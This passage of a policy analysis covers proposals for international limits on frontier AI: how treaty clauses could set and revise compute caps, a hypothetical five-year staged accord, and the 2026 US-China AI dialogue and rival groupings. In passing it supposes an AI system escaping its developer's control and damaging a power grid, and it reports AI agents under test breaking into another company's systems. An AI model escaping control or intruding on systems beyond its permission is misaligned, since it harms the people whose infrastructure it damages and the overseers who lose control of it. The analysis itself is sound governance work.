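Under a minimum participation clause, a cap would start only once its members held a set share of the world's AI compute. The United States has 72% and China about 10%, so the United States could block the cap if the required share were above 28%, and China could if it were above 90%. The clause makes less sense for a chip register, where early members give up little. Tlatelolco's waiver, which let willing countries begin at once, is a better model for a register.

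Proposals differ on how often members or a technical body should revise thresholds. Miotti and Wasil want a meeting at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who research compute thresholds, suggest reviews as often as every couple of months. A body whose decisions bind all members, as majority votes on Montreal's adjustments do, could lower thresholds as algorithms improve. Frontier states would probably insist on a veto, as they have in MIRI's treaty, and any one of them could then block a lower threshold.

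Shipping law offers a compromise called tacit acceptance. Under the 1960 version of SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the members had formally accepted it. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none came into force. Under the 1974 version, most technical amendments adopted by a two-thirds vote take effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the members, or from members with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Security rules for ships and ports, adopted in December 2002, were in force by July 2004.

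An AI treaty could copy this procedure and count compute instead of tonnage. The United States could then block any amendment alone, whereas China would need many other members to object too. Tacit acceptance would still help when governments don't object but are slow to ratify. However, SOLAS exempts a government that objects to an amendment, even if everyone else accepts it. Such an exemption is tolerable for a reporting form, but exempting a frontier state from a lower cap would defeat the cap's purpose.

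An incident trigger would tie a stricter rule to a specified event. For example, if an AI system escaped its developer's control and damaged a power grid, the training threshold could fall by a factor of ten after 30 days unless two-thirds of the members voted to block the change. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked in a similar way. After a complaint of serious violations, United Nations sanctions would return in 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could use its veto to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, although Russia and China disputed its validity.

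With an AI trigger, the parties would probably argue about whether the event had happened. The developer and its home government would hold most of the evidence and could delay the stricter rule by withholding it. An independent panel could decide from whatever evidence it had, but a frontier state that disagreed could still leave the treaty.

Clauses that set fixed review dates are the weakest of these, because they only require governments to meet. Scher and colleagues propose a review conference every three years. A threshold left unchanged for that long could become far too loose, but any country with a veto over amendments could block the conference from updating it.

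### How would the limits end?

Governments may refuse to accept a limit if they can't see how it would end. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for ending one, though the details remain open. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend), and experts would have to agree that the researchers' methods worked on superintelligence. Strong controls on misuse would also have to be in place, and development would resume in a project under global monitoring.

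Earlier treaties offer little guidance on moving from one step to the next. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed eight cases, including the NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement. None of them set out conditions for ending the whole agreement, and they mainly cover withdrawal by a single country.

Finke imagines a compute cap signed by NATO's members and China, which they would raise in steps. In his view, a condition for raising the cap should above all track whether the danger has fallen. His next priority is preserving each government's freedom to act, followed by how easily others can verify the condition, and finally precedent. These aims often conflict. For example, everyone can verify that a date has passed, but the date has no connection to the danger. A council of experts could judge the danger better, but governments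 might weigh the risks differently and resent being bound by the council's judgment.

He recommends stopping for a fixed period. A new organisation would start work at the beginning of that period and specify the conditions under which developers could safely continue. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. The main attraction is that governments could agree to stop before they agreed on what "safe" means.

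A fixed period has its own risks, some of which Finke describes. Developers who expect the cap to lapse can spend the time preparing for a race, and lobbyists know when to apply pressure. The Washington Naval Treaty had a similar weakness. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave when the treaty's initial term ended in 1936, and in 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the size the treaty had allowed.

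Much would therefore depend on what happens to the cap if the new organisation has not agreed on terms by the deadline. If the cap lapses, a member that wants to resume has a reason to obstruct agreement. If the cap continues, a member that is behind can obstruct agreement to hold back its rivals. Continuing the cap is safer if the danger is as serious as supporters of a cap believe, but it makes it harder to get a leading country to sign.

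Withdrawal rules involve a similar choice. Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must give up or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. It is hard to see who would enforce this on the United States. Finke suggests four months, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre, so that members could respond if an outsider suddenly began to catch up. A shorter notice period might make frontier states more willing to sign, but it would give the other members less time to react if one left to race ahead.

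### A hypothetical sequence over five years

Suppose twelve countries without frontier developers, which together have 10% of the world's AI compute, begin a staged agreement in 2027. The timetable below is optimistic, because Southeast Asia's digital agreement alone took 38 months to negotiate.

| Year | Step | Does it need a frontier state's consent? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | Companies report serious AI incidents that affect the twelve countries | No, but incidents inside foreign laboratories would stay hidden without it |
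| 2028 | The twelve register every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents on their territory | No |
| 2029 | Chipmakers report where all new AI chips go, worldwide | Yes, from the United States for American companies' records and from China for its own chips |
| 2030 | Developers announce training runs above 10^26 FLOP and admit inspectors | Yes, for runs in the United States or China |
| 2031 | A cap on training takes effect | Yes, from both at the same time |

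The twelve can complete the first two steps by themselves. In 2027 they could make incident reporting a condition of selling AI services in their markets, which most developers would probably accept. In 2028 they would count the chips in their own data centres and record them in a register covering 10% of the world's compute. Adding the United States would raise that share to about 82%, and adding China as well would raise it to about 92%.

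The twelve first need a frontier state's consent in 2029, well before the cap. The United States might agree to a worldwide register because it already wants to know which chips smugglers take to China. But if American officials used the register mainly to enforce export controls, China would have a strong reason to stay out. To avoid this, the twelve would probably have to keep individual records confidential and publish only totals, which would make the register less useful to the United States.

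The cap may be out of date by the time it takes effect. Suppose the twelve write its text in 2028, with a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a clause that delays its start until both the United States and China have ratified. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the limit would have to be about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP by 2031 to have the same effect. The twelve could let a technical body set the number just before the cap begins, but then the United States and China would be ratifying a limit they had not seen. If they insist on approving the number, writing the text in 2028 will have saved only part of the negotiation.

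The United States or China could also refuse at any point from 2029 onwards. The twelve would keep their incident reports and their own register, and could cap training at home, but developers could rent chips elsewhere. If a serious accident in 2029 frightened both governments, they might skip the year of announcements and inspections and go straight to a cap. The twelve could give them a tested reporting form and a register of a tenth of the world's chips, but the two countries would still have to count most of the rest themselves.

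## Do regional accords help or delay an agreement between the United States and China?

Regional accords seem to have done little so far to help or delay an agreement between the United States and China. In the second half of 2026 the two countries agreed to talk about the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, apparently for their own reasons. Neither has adopted a standard written by a regional group or a coalition, and no accord has barred its members from a wider agreement. An early accord could help most by settling questions the two governments have left open, such as what counts as an AI incident.

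### What the two governments have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Washington they set up a dialogue on AI. The White House calls it the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for the technology, and China's State Council calls it the China-US AI Dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are otherwise similar. In them, the two sides agree to exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November, and open a communication channel for incidents.

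Some people have compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (The Tribune, 2026), an opinion article, argues that the hotline worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese company's servers, Beijing might see an attack where Washington saw a test that had gone wrong.

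By mid-November the channel was still not working, and the two governments relied on direct contact between senior officials, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had discussed the channel with China's vice premier, described the dialogue's aims on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Either government could do all of this without changing its rules for developers.

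The day after the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His wording, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, leaves the scope unclear because he referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". The broader version could affect air defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles, while the narrower one might apply only to the decision to launch an attack.

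VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included the understanding, so there is no text to settle the question. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing. The Shenzhen understanding covers more kinds of decision, but it would be harder to hold either side to it.

Trump went a little further on 20 November, telling reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. His tone had still changed since before the September summit, when he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

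None of these arrangements limits how much compute a developer may use, how capable a model may become, or who may release one, and none lets either government check what the other is doing. The dispute over chips also continues. The United States tightened its controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

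### Where should an agreement begin?

The governments behind the Call for Control want willing countries to start. The best argument for this is that somebody has to write the definitions, and these countries can begin now. The Tribune warns that a dialogue about stability between two powers could grow into an effort to set rules for everyone else. If thirty countries had already agreed on what an incident is and which models need testing, they could offer the United States and China a text to start from. Both powers also want customers abroad, which gives other countries some influence over them, though neither power has to use the text.

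MIRI and the AI Frontiers commentary on mutual inspections would instead begin with an agreement between the United States and China. The two countries hold most of the world's AI compute, and an accord that leaves them out can't remove each one's fear that the other will get ahead. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes the more modest argument that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis comes.

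GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from a Geneva security institute, suggests four dangers that the United States and China could discuss: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI systems that their operators can't control. It says these dangers worry governments with very different political systems, and argues that international rules on civil aviation and nuclear safety also began with narrow, practical steps.

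Both governments sometimes talk this way. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent has spoken of reconciling "the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership".

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) think the United States and China may not reach an agreement until there is a crisis. The United States can regulate its companies through domestic law whenever it likes, so it has no incentive to restrain them by treaty. China can't accept verification that gives outsiders access to model weights and training processes. A crisis could change both positions by making inaction too damaging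 and leaving governments less time to object.

They recommend preparing while waiting, by drafting treaties with agreed red lines, giving AI safety institutes formal powers to act in an emergency, and building tools to shut models down. One of their examples is the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of April 1986. Five months later, governments adopted two conventions, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping the countries affected. They could move that fast partly because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on reporting the year before. But the conventions put no limits on reactors, so even Chernobyl is better evidence for reporting duties than for a cap.

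Events since the paper came out in March partly support it. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Call for Control cited such cases, and the US-China incident channel followed in September. Trump announced his joint guardrails while under pressure from a growing number of technology outages in the United States. These incidents fell well short of a catastrophe, and governments responded with talks and promises to share information.

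A disaster large enough to prompt a cap could come too late, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copied it. It could also set the two countries against each other. If a Chinese model caused a blackout in Texas, American leaders might retaliate before they considered a treaty.

The US government holds the fourth position, that limits sacrifice too much. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not permit rules that "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology", according to VOA. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had rejected centralised international control of AI at the UN Security Council in September.

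The arguments for this position are stronger than its slogans. If better models would speed up medical research, delaying them means some people die who would have lived. A country that stops while its rival secretly continues also loses its military advantage. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who proposed slowing down, concedes that a verifiable limit between the two countries may not be achievable. Bessent says an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

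China's government speaks more favorably of international rules, but it hasn't offered to limit its developers either. It presents AI as a matter of countries' right to develop, and in September Xi promoted a Chinese-led open-source AI network for poorer countries. The Tribune argues that Beijing enjoys the moral high ground "while conceding nothing on capability".

How much progress would be lost is very uncertain. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a conservative estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by about 0.5% over ten years. If those gains arrived evenly, a two-year pause in all of them would leave productivity about 0.1% lower than it would otherwise be. A cap on frontier training would reduce productivity by less, since existing models would stay in use. Opponents of limits expect far larger gains, and so do many supporters, who worry about AI because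 they expect it to become very capable.

### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The United States and China also each lead a grouping on AI. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Its stated purpose was to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use it to pressure other countries.

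On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), commits them to protect the technologies and infrastructure that AI supply chains need, from chip-making materials to ports and power. They plan working groups on subjects including innovation policy, AI adoption and security. According to Anews, Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later.

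China's grouping is larger and has broader aims. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body headquartered there. The founders include China, Russia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The news site Arab48 adds Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Belarus and Serbia, and counts 10 African and 12 Asian members.

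The organization is supposed to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xi said it answered the call of the Global South, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

Neither group's published aims include a rule on training, testing or incident reporting that the other could adopt. The San Francisco Declaration doesn't name China, but its members promise to keep sensitive technology from "hostile actors", and China seems very unlikely to join on those terms. Asked about the declaration, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings. Washington could probably accept the Chinese-led organization's stated aims, which are very general, but not its leadership.

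Countries in both the American and Chinese-led groups have backed coalition texts on frontier risk. They include at least five of America's nine partners. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the Call for Control, and Britain and Japan joined the Paris Call only days before signing the San Francisco Declaration. Kazakhstan, a founder of the Chinese-led organization, also signed the Call for Control.

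The groupings could still complicate a regional accord. In Southeast Asia, Singapore is in Pax Silica, while Indonesia and Laos helped found the Chinese-led organization. If the region set up a shared register of AI chips, American officials might object to Singapore giving data on its supply chain to governments that work closely with Beijing. Indonesia might suspect the register existed to enforce American export controls.

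Baldwin's domino theory depends on a benefit that outsiders fear losing. Pax Silica, unlike most safety coalitions, has one in access to American chips. The United States could spread a testing standard by making it a condition of that access. But the same benefit could create Bhagwati's problem, because members with privileged access might resist sharing it with everyone. Members also can't be sure what they will gain. Five days after the signing, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, which would threaten the campus planned in Abu Dhabi.

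National rules offer the most promising common ground. GCSP reports that South Korea and China both single out models for special attention at roughly 10^26 FLOP, and that a bill in the US Congress would set a comparable threshold. New York and China also require companies to report serious incidents quickly, within about 72 hours in New York. These rules differ in legal force, and the federal bill was only a discussion draft, but a threshold that South Korea and China already use would be easier to negotiate than a new one.

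### What the UN talks on cyber norms suggest

The United Nations has sought agreement on how states should behave in cyberspace since 2004, when it first convened a Group of Governmental Experts. The group began with only 15 countries, but they included the United States, Russia and China. In 2015 it agreed on 11 voluntary norms, which the General Assembly endorsed, including that states should not attack each other's critical infrastructure and should help when another state asks.

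The next group deadlocked in 2017 over self-defence and the laws of war, according to the Indian Express opinion column *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. In 2018 the General Assembly split the talks between a Russian-sponsored working group open to every UN member and a new group of experts backed by the United States. Both reaffirmed the 11 norms in 2021. A permanent UN forum has since taken over, but there are still no binding rules.

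The norms probably survived the split because the rivals had accepted them beforehand. If the United States and its allies had written them alone, Russia would have had little reason to adopt them in its own track. This is decent evidence for involving the main rivals early, at least in agreeing on basic terms.

But the rivals' agreement did little to restrain them. In December 2015, the month the General Assembly endorsed the norms, hackers cut power to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The norms also took 11 years to negotiate, which would be far too slow for frontier AI.

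The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which opened for signature in 2001, began with a coalition that did not include Russia or China. The United States helped write it and later joined, and it now has about 80 parties. Russia refused to join and campaigned for a separate UN treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. Leaving out a main rival therefore led to a competing treaty, but the negotiators of that treaty borrowed many of the Budapest Convention's definitions.

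The Indian Express column concludes that no one can reach consensus until rivals join the talks, but that the world can't wait a decade for them to agree. It calls on middle powers to "build an architecture both giants can later join". The cyber talks suggest that such an architecture would have a better chance if American and Chinese officials at least saw the drafts.

### Signs of help and delay

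The table lists signs that an early accord has made a joint American and Chinese limit easier or harder to reach, along with the record up to early December 2026.

| Sign | What it would suggest | Record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A frontier state adopts a coalition's standard | Help | No known case |
| The US-China dialogue uses a coalition's definitions or tests | Help | Nothing public |
| An accord bars its members from a wider agreement | Delay | No known case |
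| Governments treat weak rules as sufficient | Delay | Some statements from the EU and the United States |

The Call for Control probably did not help bring about the incident channel, though it also asked governments to report incidents to each other. Bessent was already discussing the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the Call came out. His interest in testing models before release also has a domestic explanation. In June, Trump had ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme giving the government up to 30 days' access to new models before their release.

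Compute thresholds also give no support to the idea that the EU's figure is spreading to frontier states. The EU set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP in 2024, and China might have chosen the same figure if it had used the EU's law as a model. China's threshold of about 10^26 is closer to the one in Biden's revoked order, though China and the United States may only have wanted to exempt smaller models.

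The best evidence that regional accords delay a US-China agreement is the EU technology commissioner's statement that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. Company pledges in the United States may well delay binding rules in a similar way. The Indian Express column says of the White House Accord that "Self-regulation is now American doctrine". But those pledges didn't come from a regional accord.

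A coalition's work could also help the negotiations in ways that are hard to see. The United States belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, along with Britain, Japan and several other countries. American officials could bring tests developed by the network to their talks with China without announcing it publicly. A definition of an AI incident would be easier to trace. Singapore's proposed reporting pilot would need such a definition, and the channel between Washington and Beijing needs one too.
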